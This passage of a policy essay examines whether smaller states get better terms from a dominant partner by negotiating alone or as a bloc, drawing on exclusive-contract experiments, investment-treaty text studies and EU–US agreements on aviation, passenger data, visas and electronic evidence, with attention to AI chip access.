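| Equal, at once | 0–100% | 53% | 0–450 | 286 | 143 | 791 |
| Unequal, at once | 100% | 59% | 0–336 | 254 | 166 | 755 |
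| In turn, first offer public | 100% | 81% | 0–1 | 248 | 214 | 658 |
| In turn, first offer secret | 100% | 74% | 0–1 | 261 | 194 | 693 |

With equal offers, the buyers refused 65% of the time but still ended up with the harmful contract in 53% of rounds, because only one buyer had to sign. Allowing unequal offers made no significant difference, although in theory it should have made exclusion certain. Approaching the buyers one at a time significantly raised the exclusion rate.

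The theory's predictions were least accurate on price. Sellers who approached the buyers in turn paid about 250 points for something the theory predicted would be nearly free. This covered only about 37% of the buyers' joint loss, so the better price buyers got by holding out was far less than what they lost by not refusing together. These sellers still earned more than the other sellers because they succeeded more often, and their buyers earned the least.

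Sellers who made unequal offers at the same time earned less when they followed the divide-and-conquer strategy closely. In about 27% of cases, they offered one buyer more than 335 points and the other almost nothing, and they earned 119 points on average. Other combinations earned 183, and two moderate offers, each between 36 and 236 points, earned 208. With two moderate offers, each buyer had to worry that the other would sign. A dominant partner may therefore not need to make any state a very generous offer, and a smaller state that watches only for a generous side deal with a neighbour could miss the danger.

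### Why the first signature was expensive

The first buyer received an average offer of 182 points when the offer was public and 186 when it was secret. First buyers almost never accepted less than 36. Boone and colleagues compare this with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People often reject small shares even though doing so costs them money, and most proposers expect this and offer more.

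First buyers may have refused for reasons beyond dislike of a mean offer, because refusing also had a fair chance of blocking the contract. After a first buyer refused, the contract took hold only 51% of the time when the first offer was public and 43% when it was secret. In theory, the seller can still secure the contract by offering the second buyer slightly more than 335. The student sellers offered that much in only 56% to 64% of cases, and the second buyers turned down at least a quarter of those offers, although accepting would have earned them slightly more.

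At those rates, a first buyer who refused could expect roughly 329 points in the public version and 356 in the secret one. To do as well by signing, the buyer needed a payment of about 164 or 191 points, which is close to what sellers offered. Whatever their motives, first buyers who held out for a substantial payment were therefore acting reasonably given their chances. About half of first buyers' refusals in Copenhagen protected both buyers, although the model predicts that such refusals are futile. This is encouraging for a government that a dominant partner approaches first.

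Boone and colleagues also show that the Nash bargaining solution predicts that the first buyer's signature will be expensive if buyers can bargain over the price instead of only accepting or rejecting an offer. The calculation starts with the second buyer.

1. *The first buyer has refused.* Without a deal, the seller and the second buyer would earn 50 and 500, or 550 together. With one they would earn 665, a gain of 115. The buyer gets back its loss of 335 plus half of the gain, or 392.5 in all, and the seller is left with 107.5.

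2. *The first buyer is deciding.* It can foresee that after a refusal it would earn 165 and the seller 107.5, or 272.5 together. If it signs, they earn 665. Half of the gain is about 196, so that is the price of the first signature.

The calculated result is close to the offers that first buyers received, but the fit is much worse for second buyers, who were offered about 277 points after a refusal. The calculation still suggests that a state should get more for signing early if it can make counter-offers, although the agreement would leave the group worse off.

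Prices moved slightly towards the theory as participants gained experience. By the paper's estimates, the cost of exclusion fell by about 2 points a round when sellers approached buyers in turn and the first offer was public, but rose when sellers made their offers at the same time. Participants played only twenty rounds, and a foreign ministry that has negotiated the same kind of agreement with dozens of countries might have to offer less for each signature than a student would.

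### When the buyers can talk

The Copenhagen buyers could not talk to each other. In an earlier experiment, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, Landeo and Spier (2009) let some buyers tell each other their intentions before deciding, though these statements were not binding. The game again had one seller and two buyers, but the seller could choose from only four payments and earned nothing if both buyers refused. Landeo (2015), in *Exclusionary Vertical Restraints and Antitrust*, surveys this and similar experiments and reports the direction of the effects but not their size.

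Buyers who could not talk to each other often failed to refuse together, and requiring equal offers did not help them. When they could talk and the offers had to be equal, exclusion became less common and sellers offered more. This contradicts the standard theory, in which unenforceable promises should change nothing. But when unequal offers were allowed, talk among buyers led sellers to use divide-and-conquer offers more often, and exclusion was more likely than under the equal-offer rule.

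This suggests that consultation works best for smaller states when they also commit to accept only terms open to everyone. A framework that sets minimum terms provides some of this protection, but the dominant partner can still offer one member something extra. To prevent that, the framework would also need to limit what a member may accept on its own.

*An experimental study of exclusive contracts* (Smith, 2011) varied the number of buyers and the share of them that had to sign. Sellers had to make every buyer the same offer. Talk again reduced exclusion, while the number of buyers had no significant effect. The result on buyer numbers does not refute the prediction that large groups are easier to divide, because that prediction relies on sellers approaching buyers in turn or offering them different amounts, and Smith's sellers could do neither.

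Exclusion was also less likely when it required a larger share of buyers to sign. A joint AI project should therefore be harder to block if it needs only two or three governments as customers than if it needs ten.

Landeo and Spier also varied who made the offers. Some buyers faced a human seller, while others knew they faced a computer that repeated the pattern of offers from an earlier human session. When talk was allowed, human sellers excluded the rival more often. Landeo suggests that buyers felt obliged to reciprocate when a person made an offer that seemed fair, and that the rival was at a disadvantage because no person represented it.

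*Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012) then added a fourth participant to play the rival, who earned money only if both buyers refused. In some sessions, the rival could send both buyers messages after they had seen their offers. Exclusion became less likely, and sellers made more generous offers. A joint AI model that several governments are still discussing has the same disadvantage as a rival that no participant plays, since few people's jobs depend on it. It might help to have a company or host government ready to argue for the project while members consider American offers. The effect could be smaller, though, because diplomats are probably less moved by a friendly offer than students are.

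### Public signatures and secret terms

Governments often announce that they have signed an agreement without publishing all its terms. Similarly, in the secret version of the Copenhagen game, the second buyer knew that the first had signed but not for how much. Hiding the amount had no significant effect on exclusion. A second state may therefore learn most of what matters to its decision from the announcement alone, and pressing for the terms to be published would not protect it much.

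The evidence is less clear when the seller makes private offers to everyone at once. Landeo and Spier's 2008 working paper reported that secrecy made it harder for the seller to exclude the rival profitably, but the abstract of the published version does not mention this result. Boone and colleagues tested a similar version and found no significant change in the rate of exclusion. Their sellers also paid significantly less than sellers who had to make equal offers in public.

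Earlier sessions by the same team produced a different result for offers made in turn. All the students first played the game with equal offers, and afterwards, approaching buyers in turn increased exclusion only if the first offer was secret. The team suggests that students who had done fairly well in the first game expected to keep doing so, which made them harder to divide. The team treats its later data as superseding these sessions, although Landeo's survey still reports the older result as the team's finding. The earlier sessions are weak evidence that a group of states that has already refused a bad offer together may find it easier to do so again.

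Making contracts public can also help a seller that wants to profit from scarcity. In *Vertical foreclosure in experimental markets* (Martin, Normann and Snyder, 2001), one supplier sold to two competing customers. Each customer would pay more if the other received less, but after the first sale the supplier was tempted to sell too much to the second. Public contracts helped the supplier keep output down to the monopoly level. Owning one of the customers also helped, and it let the supplier take more from the other.

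A state that pays for priority access to chips similarly worries about what its supplier has promised others. If the dominant partner publishes its commitments, it can charge more for priority, at the expense of states further down the list. The United States might favour its frontier developers when chips are short, even though it does not own them. Foreign buyers would then be in roughly the same position as the customer that the supplier did not own.

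### From students to governments

The stakes in Copenhagen were small. The 335 points that a buyer lost through exclusion were worth 6.7 Danish kroner, or about 90 euro cents, and participants earned 19 euros on average for a session of about 90 minutes. It is easier to turn down an insulting offer when doing so costs so little. A government that risks losing access to chips might accept less than the students did. But unlike the students, it may have to get a deal ratified at home, and its voters and parliament might punish it for signing a lopsided one.

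The Copenhagen students were also strangers who moved between groups. Neighbouring states deal with each other for decades, so they have more reason to keep an informal promise to refuse. Long relationships also help the dominant partner, because it can build a reputation for punishing states that refuse. The sellers in these games could only offer money, not raise a tariff or end visa-free travel, so the observed rates of exclusion are a poor guide to how often states give in to threats.

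The Copenhagen game also did not allow for differences between buyers. *Naked Exclusion with Heterogeneous Buyers* (Chen and Zápal, 2022) shows in theory that several standard results change when some buyers are larger than others. Approaching buyers one at a time can then let the rival enter when simultaneous offers would have kept it out. In some cases the rival enters even though some buyers have signed exclusive contracts, and the small buyers bear the loss. For a coalition that included both Germany and Estonia, this model would fit better than the game the students played.

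Two dominant partners may also compete for the same state. In *Manufacturers' Dilemma Falling into Exclusive-Offer Competition* (Kitamura, Matsushima and colleagues, 2025), two suppliers made exclusive offers to a single buyer, and exclusion was more likely when the suppliers had more bargaining power. A government that both Washington and Beijing want an agreement with is closer to this buyer than to the buyers in Copenhagen, at least if it has something both need.

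The largest limitation of the Copenhagen, Landeo–Spier and Smith experiments for comparing bilateral and bloc-level agreements is that buyers always decided for themselves. Some could talk to each other first, but none could let a common negotiator make a decision that bound them all. The experiments therefore model the difference between states that consult each other and states that do not.

Boone and colleagues advise antitrust authorities to be suspicious of a company that signs exclusive contracts with its customers one after another, because they see no reason a company with legitimate aims would need to stagger them. The same inference would be unsafe in diplomacy, because a foreign ministry may have only a few negotiators for a subject and its partners hold elections at different times. Its agreements will often come one at a time even if it has no plan to divide its partners.

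## Statistical studies of treaty texts and terms

Governments negotiating investment treaties have much more at stake than students in a laboratory, and they have signed thousands of these treaties. In a bilateral investment treaty, each of two states promises to protect the other's investors. One is usually a rich country whose firms invest abroad and the other a developing country that wants their money, so the dominant partner is fairly clear.

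Researchers can use these treaties to test two arguments about power. One is that smaller states compete with each other and so individually sign away what they defended as a group. The other is that powerful states gain when international law consists of many narrow agreements.

### Refusing together and signing alone

In a 1938 dispute with Mexico, the US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, insisted that governments taking foreigners' property owe "prompt, adequate, and effective" payment. Developing countries later campaigned against this "Hull Rule" at the United Nations. In 1973 the General Assembly voted 108 to one, with 16 abstentions, that each state could decide how much compensation to pay.

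Over the same period, many of these countries signed treaties that bound them more tightly than the Hull Rule had. Under a typical treaty, a government that broke its contract with an investor also broke international law, and the investor could take it to binding arbitration. West Germany signed the first such treaty, with Pakistan, in 1959 and had more than forty by the mid-1970s. *Why LDCs [less developed countries] Sign Treaties That Hurt Them* (Guzman, 1998) reports that there were 1,010 worldwide by July 1996.

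Guzman doubts that these governments had changed their minds, because most developing countries took part in both movements at once. He attributes their behaviour to the different incentives they faced alone and as a group.

1. A country that can make binding promises is safer for investors, so it attracts more of them. Many would otherwise have gone to another developing country.

2. The other countries lose investment until they sign too. Each one therefore does better by signing, whatever the rest do.

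3. Once all have signed, none has an advantage. They compete by offering tax breaks and looser regulation, until the country that wins an investment gains little from it.

4. If none had signed, fewer firms would have come. But each government could have changed the terms after the money arrived, and so kept more of the return.

Suppose a country attracts investment worth 10 without treaties and keeps half of it. If treaties raise the investment to 14 but competition cuts the country's share to a quarter, it keeps 3.5 instead of 5. At that share, investment would have to reach 20 for the country to break even.

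The argument therefore depends on whether investors switch easily between developing countries but seldom leave the whole group for richer ones. Guzman thought this assumption reasonable but left it for others to test. He also thought the treaties made the world as a whole richer, so his objection is about who gets the gains.

In Guzman's argument, smaller states undercut each other without anyone inducing them to, whereas divide and conquer requires a dominant partner with a plan. A promise to refuse side deals would still help, but it would have to cover every country that could plausibly host the same investment.

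*The BIT Generation's Emergence as a Collective Action Problem* disputes that the countries faced a prisoner's dilemma. Since 1959 they have joined or rejected the treaty system at different times, and they may benefit from sharing one system. If so, a later signatory could gain from earlier signatures instead of merely making up for a disadvantage they caused. Lauge Poulsen, a political scientist, told the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) that some governments signed to build diplomatic ties or promote reform at home, but he considered the hope of attracting investment by far the most important motive.

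Gertz, Jandhyala and Poulsen (2018) note in *Legalization, Diplomacy, and Development* that studies of whether the treaties attracted investment have produced mixed results. Even a clear positive result would not refute Guzman. Suppose a treaty brings its signatory 10 units of new investment, 8 of which would otherwise have gone to a neighbour. A study comparing the two countries would find that the gap between them had widened by 18 units, although their combined investment had risen by only 2.

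### Many narrow agreements

In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), Benvenisti and Downs argue that the spread of overlapping international institutions, which many legal theorists regarded as healthy competition, serves powerful states. They describe four strategies these states use: writing many agreements that each cover one narrow function, negotiating in one-off or infrequent meetings, giving treaty bodies little authority, and threatening to leave a regime or switch to another.

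Each strategy makes it harder for weaker states to combine. In broad talks, a state that needs chips can back another's demand on data protection in return for support on chips. Separate talks on each subject prevent that exchange. Without a permanent forum, weaker states have to rebuild their alliance for each negotiation. A treaty body with little authority cannot develop the rules in their favour. The threat to leave works best for a state with alternatives, which is usually the stronger one.

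Investment law is highly fragmented. Guzman counted only eight multilateral investment treaties in 1996, compared with 1,010 bilateral ones. Yet rich countries tried to write a single multilateral text at the OECD, their main economic forum, until the talks stalled in 1998. This suggests that they did not always prefer fragmentation, although a text written among themselves might not have given developing countries much say either.

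The political scientist Beth Simmons connects the two arguments in *Bargaining over BITs, Arbitrating Awards* (2014). She argues that decentralised treaty-making encouraged governments to compete for treaties and made the relative power of each pair of states more important. Developing countries were more likely to sign, and to bind themselves more tightly, when their bargaining position was weak, as Guzman's account would predict. This finding supports Benvenisti and Downs less strongly, because nobody can observe what the same countries would have accepted under a single worldwide investment treaty.

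### Tracing the wording of a treaty

Negotiators rarely publish who proposed which clause, so researchers infer it from the text. One method searches for passages of at least six consecutive words that appear in both an earlier and a later agreement.

Frank (2023), in *Power by Proxy*, gives two clauses on geographical indications, which are product names tied to a place, such as Champagne. The earlier clause comes from the Pacific trade agreement now called the CPTPP, and the later from the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which 15 Asian and Pacific countries signed in 2020. Both require governments to allow for cancelling a name's protection if the name no longer meets the original conditions. The table breaks the clauses into their matching passages.

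| Matching passage | Words in both | Extra words in the CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| "No Party shall preclude the possibility that the protection" | 9 | "or recognition" |
| "of a geographical indication may be cancelled … the protected" | 16 | "or recognised" |
| "term has ceased meeting the conditions upon which the protection" | 10 | "or recognition" |
| "was originally granted in that Party" | 6 | none |

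All four passages are long enough to count, so 41 words match. That is the whole of the RCEP clause but only 87% of the 47-word CPTPP clause, so a percentage of copied text means little unless the reader knows which document it refers to. The example also shows a weakness of the method, because the overlap remains very high even though the RCEP clause leaves out "recognition", which could matter to a lawyer.

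Another measure, the *Jaccard distance*, ignores the order of longer passages. The researcher cuts each text into overlapping strings of five characters and divides the number of strings the texts share by the number that occur in either. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the distance, so identical texts have a distance of 0. "Treaty" yields *treat* and *reaty*, while "treaties" yields *treat*, *reati*, *eatie* and *aties*. They share one string out of five, so the distance is 0.8.

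Researchers can also read each treaty and code whether it contains a particular clause, such as consent to arbitration. This gets closer to what the clause does, but it depends on how well the categories fit the law. Yackee (2013), a law professor, argues that political scientists need legal experts to check this, using a study of bargaining over arbitration clauses as his example. A treaty might mention an arbitration centre but still require the government's consent to each case. Giving it the same code as a treaty that gives consent in advance would hide the difference that matters most to the government.

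Finally, many states publish a model treaty that they use as their opening text, and researchers can measure how far the signed version departs from it. The other methods lack this starting point. If both sides have a model, the signed text should be closer to the model of the side that got more of its wording.

### Who wrote the investment treaties

Alschner and Skougarevskiy's *Mapping the Universe of International Investment Agreements* (2016) applies the Jaccard measure to more than 2,100 agreements containing some 24,000 articles. Their summary in IISD's *Mappinginvestmenttreaties.com* (2016) compares 1,628 English-language bilateral treaties, which form about 1.3 million pairs.

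The researchers reasoned that if rich countries write the treaties, a rich country's agreements with different partners should closely resemble each other, while a poor country's should vary by partner. When they sorted the treaties by the richer party, clear blocks of similar text appeared, but none appeared when they sorted by the poorer party. The United Kingdom was the most consistent, with an average similarity of more than 70% across over 100 treaties signed over 35 years, about twice the figure for Egypt or Pakistan.

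India's treaties were more consistent than its income would predict, and Switzerland's were less consistent. Mauritius accepted the wording of developed countries, but its treaties with India, Ghana and Egypt were closer to its own earlier agreements than to those of its larger partners. Alschner and Skougarevskiy attribute this to a coherent policy and in-house expertise. A small state can develop both without joining a bloc, but they did not help Mauritius in negotiations with the partners that had the most power over it.

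Experience may help too. *Last Year's Model?* (2022), a conference paper, argues that signed treaties depart further from one side's model when the other side has extensive experience of arbitration with investors. In a later essay, *Global laboratory of investment law reform alternatives*, Alschner finds that investment treaties have become more diverse than ever, partly because many developing countries now write rules instead of accepting those of others. The one-sidedness of the early treaties was therefore not permanent, though losing arbitration cases is an expensive way to learn.

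Allee and Peinhardt (2010), in *Delegating Differences*, coded nearly 1,500 treaties for clauses that send disputes to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Developing countries often disliked these clauses, especially when the clauses threatened their sovereignty, but those that depended heavily on the world economy were more likely to accept them. Some rich countries insisted less on the clauses when they had historical or military ties with the partner. An ally may therefore get milder terms by negotiating alone, which would give it less reason to join a bloc.

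These clauses give investors recourse against the smaller state. The evidence that weak states accept arbitration does not show that they could obtain it against a dominant partner.

### A text for twelve written mostly by one

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) offered its smaller members a common text instead of a series of bilateral deals with Washington. It was not a bloc-level agreement, because each of the twelve governments negotiated for itself. President Obama promoted it as a way for America to write the rules before China did.

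Allee and Lugg (2016), in *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?*, used the six-word method to compare the text of the TPP with that of 74 trade agreements its members had signed since 1995. They calculated what share of each earlier agreement reappeared in the TPP and averaged the shares by country. The United States had the highest average, 44.7%, followed by Australia, Peru and Canada at about 33% each. Japan averaged 24.6% and Mexico 23.5%. The United States had signed all ten of the agreements with the most text in the TPP.

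These figures are the shares of the earlier agreements' text that reappeared in the TPP. They do not mean that 45% of the TPP came from the United States. Frank makes this mistake when he writes that more than half the TPP's language was copied from the American agreement with Bahrain. In fact, about half of the Bahrain agreement reappeared in the TPP.

American wording was most common in the TPP chapters where the United States had strong commercial interests. On average, 80% of the text of its earlier investment chapters and 68% of the text of its financial-services chapters reappeared in the TPP. More than 7,500 words of the TPP's investment chapter came from earlier American ones, far more than stock phrases would explain. In electronic commerce, the chapter closest to AI, Peru had the largest share of its earlier text reused, at only 26%, and the United States was second. Smaller states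 may have a better chance of getting their wording adopted on newer subjects, where fewer templates exist.

Allee and Lugg checked whether the American lead came from their choice of agreements. It remained when they used only recent agreements, excluded those between TPP members, or allowed near matches. But the average favours a country that uses the same template every time, because a country whose past agreements vary cannot match all of them, even when it gets exactly what it wants. Japan and Mexico also joined late, which may have lowered their scores as much as any lack of power.

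The text also mattered to countries outside the talks, because later members would have to accept it as it stood. The United States withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven countries had accepted American wording partly for access to the American market. They suspended some provisions that Washington had wanted but kept most of the agreement, including much of that wording, as the CPTPP.

Some of this wording also reached RCEP, which the United States had no part in negotiating. Frank compared RCEP with 110 other agreements and found the largest overlap, about 31%, with the CPTPP. Chinese wording was rare, even though China had the largest economy in the group. Seven RCEP members had also been in the TPP talks, and Frank suggests that others accepted familiar wording to make it easier to join the CPTPP later. A middle-power agreement on AI could likewise start from American text without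 American pressure in the negotiations.

However, Frank may overstate American influence because he counts the CPTPP as a US agreement. Australia or Japan may have proposed a CPTPP clause because it had come to suit them. RCEP also consisted mostly of new text, and his method cannot detect what China or India kept out.

### From similar wording to a worse bargain

Copying does not always involve pressure. Israel's 1991 treaty with Hungary overlaps by 73% with an earlier treaty between Britain and Congo, though Britain had no part in the Israeli one. Governments have reused convenient clauses for centuries. *Validation of automated dissimilarity in legal texts* (2024) traces a clause found in many trade agreements to a 1778 treaty between the United States and France, and notes that similarity is more common between neighbours. A host country may also want consistent treaties because uniform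 obligations are easier to follow.

Text comparison measures authorship, which is closer to having a say than to the value of the terms obtained. A state can gain very little despite insisting on its own wording, or do well after accepting its partner's entire draft if it gets something valuable in return that is recorded elsewhere in the deal.

Comparing bilateral and bloc-level agreements is harder still, because states choose which kind to sign. Suppose a strong state would get terms worth 6 alone and 7 in a bloc, while a weak state would get 2 alone and 4 in a bloc. If only strong states form blocs, the bloc agreements look better by 5, although the bloc added only 1. If only weak states form them, the bloc agreements look worse by 2, although each member gained 2. Researchers can adjust for income or trade, but rarely for how badly a government needed a deal that year. Simmons found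 that countries accept more binding terms when they are weak, which suggests that this need matters a great deal.

The dominant partner also influences the choice between bilateral and bloc-level agreements, as the United States did in 2009 when it refused to negotiate with the EU over fingerprint records. The samples contain only signed agreements, so they omit cases in which a group of states successfully refused a bad offer, which are some of the best results of acting together.

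A convincing comparison would follow the same states negotiating with the same partner on the same subject, before and after a change in how they negotiated that was not caused by a change in their bargaining strength. It would record both sides' opening drafts and outside options, then track the effects of the agreed terms in practice. It would also have to include neighbours that stayed out, since terms that benefit one state may harm them.

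The EU nearly provides such a case. In December 2009 the Lisbon Treaty gave it exclusive power over foreign direct investment, so Germany and Estonia, regardless of strength, switched from negotiating alone to negotiating through the EU on the same day. But the change was incomplete because many of the members' older treaties stayed in force. The EU is also the dominant partner in most investment talks with developing countries, so the change would be better evidence of what a bloc does for strong states than of how it protects weak ones.

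## European and American agreements on aviation, passenger data and police access

European governments have negotiated with the United States over air routes, passenger records, visas and police files both individually and through the EU, sometimes using both approaches within a few years. These cases are closer than the treaty statistics to a comparison of the two approaches with the same partner and subject. They also show what happened between the first American demand and the signed text.

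### Open skies

Under a system that dates from 1944, an airline needs permission from both governments to fly between two countries, and governments long traded these permissions route by route. In 1992 the United States began offering "open skies" agreements, which let the airlines of both countries fly any route between the two countries as often as they liked. The Netherlands, which had a small home market, signed first. Its airline, KLM, depended on passengers who changed planes in Amsterdam. The US government also exempted KLM and its American partner, Northwest, from antitrust law, so the two could set fares and schedules together.

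The Dutch deal put pressure on neighbouring countries, whose passengers could now reach more American cities through Amsterdam. Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and Sweden signed in 1995. Germany followed in 1996, when Lufthansa and United got their own antitrust exemption. This resembles the model in which a leading country signs first with the state whose agreement will hurt the others most. But the Netherlands did well out of signing first, and travellers gained from the extra competition, so the small states probably did better by signing alone in the 1990s than they would have by waiting to negotiate as a bloc.

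Britain held out because it had little reason to share its advantage. A 1977 treaty allowed only two airlines from each side to fly between Heathrow and the United States, and American carriers badly wanted more access to Heathrow, which had no close substitute. In the terms of the bargaining models, this made Britain indispensable.

The separate agreements had a disadvantage that no single government could remove. Each let the United States refuse any airline not owned and controlled by nationals of the signing state. Lufthansa could therefore fly to New York from Frankfurt but not from Paris, and an airline that bought a competitor in another member state risked losing the competitor's American routes. American airlines could carry passengers between some European countries on flights that had begun in the United States. Together the members had opened much of the European market to American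 airlines, while each had gained access to the American market only for its own airlines.

The European Commission asked to negotiate for all member states. In 1996 they gave it a mandate that excluded the right to fly particular routes, which was Washington's main aim, and little came of it. The Commission then sued eight members. On 5 November 2002 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the Commission's claim to full control of the subject but found that most of these states had intruded on EU powers over matters such as fares on routes within Europe. It also found the ownership clause unlawful in all eight agreements. The members could not change the clause without American consent, and in June 2003 they gave the Commission a full mandate.

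EU transport ministers rejected a first package in June 2004 because they thought it favoured the Americans. A second text, in November 2005, depended on a proposed US rule that would have let foreigners influence the management of American airlines. Congress objected and the US government withdrew the rule. Ministers accepted a deal without it in March 2007, and airlines began using the new rights a year later.

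The common text let any EU airline fly to the United States from any EU airport. It opened Heathrow to more carriers and replaced the unlawful ownership clauses. It also created a right to arbitration and a joint committee where the EU could regularly raise disputes. The right to arbitration had some practical use. After the Commission threatened arbitration in 2016, Washington granted a long-delayed permit to the Irish subsidiary of the airline Norwegian, although the threat may not have been the reason.

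The EU did not win the right for its airlines to carry passengers between American cities, and it did not get the United States to change the law that limits foreigners to 25% of the voting shares in an American airline. A follow-up agreement in 2010 offered further rights if the United States relaxed that law, which it has not done. The EU had by then conceded access to Heathrow, its best bargaining chip. Britain had obtained a right to suspend concessions if the second round of talks failed, but the 2010 agreement ended that right without changing the ownership rules.

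Smaller members did best on equal treatment, because their airlines received the same rights as Lufthansa or British Airways. The effects within a country could still be uneven. Ireland's old agreement required many transatlantic flights to stop at Shannon, in the west. The new agreement ended that requirement, which helped Dublin and hurt Shannon.

Britain had to replace these rights when it left the EU. The United States reportedly first offered a deal that brought back a strict ownership clause, which would have threatened airlines with foreign shareholders. The bilateral agreement signed in 2020 protected existing British carriers and kept most of the earlier freedoms. Britain, with access to Heathrow to bargain with, thus recovered roughly the EU's terms by itself, though it could work from the EU's existing text.

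### When a veto helps

The political scientist Sophie Meunier used these talks, among others, to study how the EU's internal rules affect what it obtains in negotiations. In *What Single Voice?* (2000), and later in her book *Trading Voices* (2005), she argues that unanimity strengthens a bloc that is defending the existing position against an outside demand, and weakens one that wants something new from its partner.

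Suppose the largest concessions five governments would accept are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale of 10. If all five must agree, their negotiator can offer at most 2, and the other side knows it cannot get more by pressing. If four votes are enough, the offer can rise to 4. The veto protects all five governments, provided the other side would rather accept 2 than have no agreement.

Now suppose the bloc wants something from the same partner, which asks for a concession of 3 in return. Four governments would accept, but the fifth can veto the deal, leaving the bloc's position unchanged and all five without the benefit.

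The dispute over farm subsidies is an example of the first situation. The Commission and the US government agreed on cuts in 1992, but France threatened to block the wider world trade deal, and in December 1993 the United States accepted softer terms. Aviation after 2003 was closer to the second situation, because the Europeans wanted changes to American law. The ministers' refusal in 2004 stopped a deal they disliked but won them little more in 2007.

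Members of a bloc can also abandon a common position under threat. When the United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over European purchasing rules that favoured EU suppliers, Germany made a separate arrangement with Washington. The German government may have had good legal and commercial reasons, but the arrangement weakened the Commission's position.

Meunier's rule is less reliable when the partner can change the status quo without an agreement, because unanimity then gives the bloc's members much less protection. A European veto over farm policy kept that policy in place, but a veto over border data could lead the partner to bring back visas, which may be worse for every member than a modest concession.

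### Passenger records

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress required airlines flying to the United States to give border officials access to their passenger name records, booking files that can include a traveller's itinerary, contact details and method of payment. Airlines that refused could be fined and lose their landing rights, but providing access risked breaking European privacy law.

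In May 2004 the EU concluded an agreement covering 34 types of passenger data, which the Americans would normally keep for three and a half years. The European Parliament challenged it, and in May 2006 the Court of Justice annulled the decisions behind it. The Court found that the EU had used internal-market powers to regulate a matter of public security. It did not decide whether the agreement violated travellers' privacy.

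The Parliament's victory left it worse off. Under the EU treaties of the time, a security agreement needed the governments' unanimous approval but not the Parliament's consent. After a short interim deal, the 2007 agreement reduced the list of passenger data to 19 categories, largely by merging old ones, and extended retention to 15 years. Any government could veto an agreement, but a veto could not stop the United States from penalising airlines.

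The Parliament gained the right to refuse such agreements when the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, and it used the threat of refusal to force new talks. The resulting agreement, in force since July 2012, requires passengers' names to be hidden after six months and limits most uses of the data to ten years, though officials can use it in terrorism cases for 15. This improved on the 2007 agreement but still allowed data to be kept far longer than the agreement the Parliament had originally attacked.

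The common text helped small members by placing their airlines under the same legal duties as everyone else's. An airline from a small country would have had little power to resist alone. The EU has since made such agreements a regular part of its diplomacy. The Brussels Times' *EU expands Passenger Name Record data-sharing to Iceland and Switzerland* lists five others already in place, including those with the United States, Canada and Australia.

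In 2017 the Court of Justice rejected a draft agreement with Canada, partly because it allowed the general retention of data on travellers who had left the country and gave no sign of being a risk. The earlier agreement with the United States raises a similar difficulty and now looks less secure, although the Court has not annulled it.

### The visa memoranda of 2008

Of the ten countries that joined the EU in 2004, only Slovenia already had visa-free travel to the United States for its citizens. By early 2008, 12 of the 27 members were still outside the visa-waiver programme, although Americans could visit all of them freely.

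If a foreign country required visas from one member's citizens, EU law in principle allowed the EU to require visas from that country's citizens throughout the bloc. But Spain, France and Italy would have risked losing American tourists to win other members' citizens the visa-free travel their own already had. The Commission held talks with Washington and published progress reports, while the EU continued to admit American tourists without visas. Czechs and Estonians could reasonably conclude that the bloc would not use its bargaining power for them.

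In August 2007 Congress gave these countries another way to join the Visa Waiver Program by letting the government admit some states whose citizens had visa refusal rates of up to 10%, instead of the usual limit of about 3%, if they cooperated on security. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) offered each government a memorandum on matters such as passenger information, lost passports and electronic travel authorisation. The Czech Republic signed in February 2008, and Estonia, Latvia, Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia signed in March.

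The Commission complained that the memoranda touched on EU powers. The governments and the Commission then agreed on two tracks, with the EU handling matters under its authority and the members handling the rest. All six joined the visa-waiver programme in November 2008. They had secured entry in less than a year, while the EU had failed to secure it for them in four years.

The fingerprint agreements that DHS made with individual member states were part of the same episode. Germany initialled one in March 2008, and several of the new visa-waiver countries signed theirs that autumn, earlier than in Propp's account, which dates the programme to 2009 and puts Greece and Italy first. The same American law also required existing members of the visa-waiver programme to provide information. Each new signature probably made it harder for the remaining governments to argue that this requirement was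 unreasonable.

The six got good terms, but their success left the other excluded members with fewer allies. Poland had to wait until 2019, and Bulgaria, Cyprus and Romania are still excluded. In 2017 the Parliament urged the Commission to bring back visa requirements for Americans, and it later sued the Commission for failing to act. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the Commission had discretion not to.

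Romania's experience also shows that a unilateral American decision guarantees little. The United States designated Romania for visa-free travel in January 2025 and cancelled the designation in May, before Romanians could use it. The cancellation might have had worse consequences for the United States if the EU had been willing to retaliate, but nothing in the EU's record suggests that it would have done so for one member.

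### Electronic evidence

Police in London investigating a local crime often need messages held by an American company. They used to have to request them through the US government, and a presidential review in 2013 put the average wait at about ten months. The CLOUD Act of 2018 allows the US government to sign agreements under which foreign authorities send orders directly to American companies and American authorities get similar access abroad.

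Britain signed its agreement in 2019 and began using it in October 2022. Australia signed in 2021, and its agreement took effect in January 2024. The EU adopted a negotiating mandate in June 2019 and opened talks that September, but it did not settle its own rules on electronic evidence until 2023. Propp reports that the Trump administration has since paused the talks.

The British agreement restricts Britain more than the United States. Britain may not use it to target American citizens anywhere, whereas the United States may not target people located in Britain but may target British citizens elsewhere. In practice, though, Britain gained much more access. According to a 2024 US Justice Department report to Congress, Britain issued more than 20,000 orders in about two years, while the United States issued only 63. Most of the companies Britain needed were in the United States, so even a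 reciprocal right benefited Britain far more.

The agreement also requires American prosecutors to get Britain's permission before using British data as evidence in a death-penalty case if Britain has declared an essential interest. It gives matching protection to American concerns about free speech. The agreement is less secure than an ordinary permanent treaty, however, because the CLOUD Act requires the US government to renew its approval of Britain every five years.

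Unlike Britain and Australia, the EU wanted one agreement to cover many countries, whose courts and police differed considerably. This was difficult because American law requires the government to certify that a partner protects civil liberties. The United States preferred a general text followed by agreements with individual members. The EU's preference for treating members equally therefore delayed access even for those that might have qualified quickly on their own.

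Those members could not simply follow Britain, because the EU had begun to legislate on the subject, which restricts what they can sign separately. A bloc can therefore prevent its members from making bilateral agreements before it has an alternative in place. On speed alone, the smaller members would have done better if they had been free to negotiate, at least if their legal systems met the American conditions.

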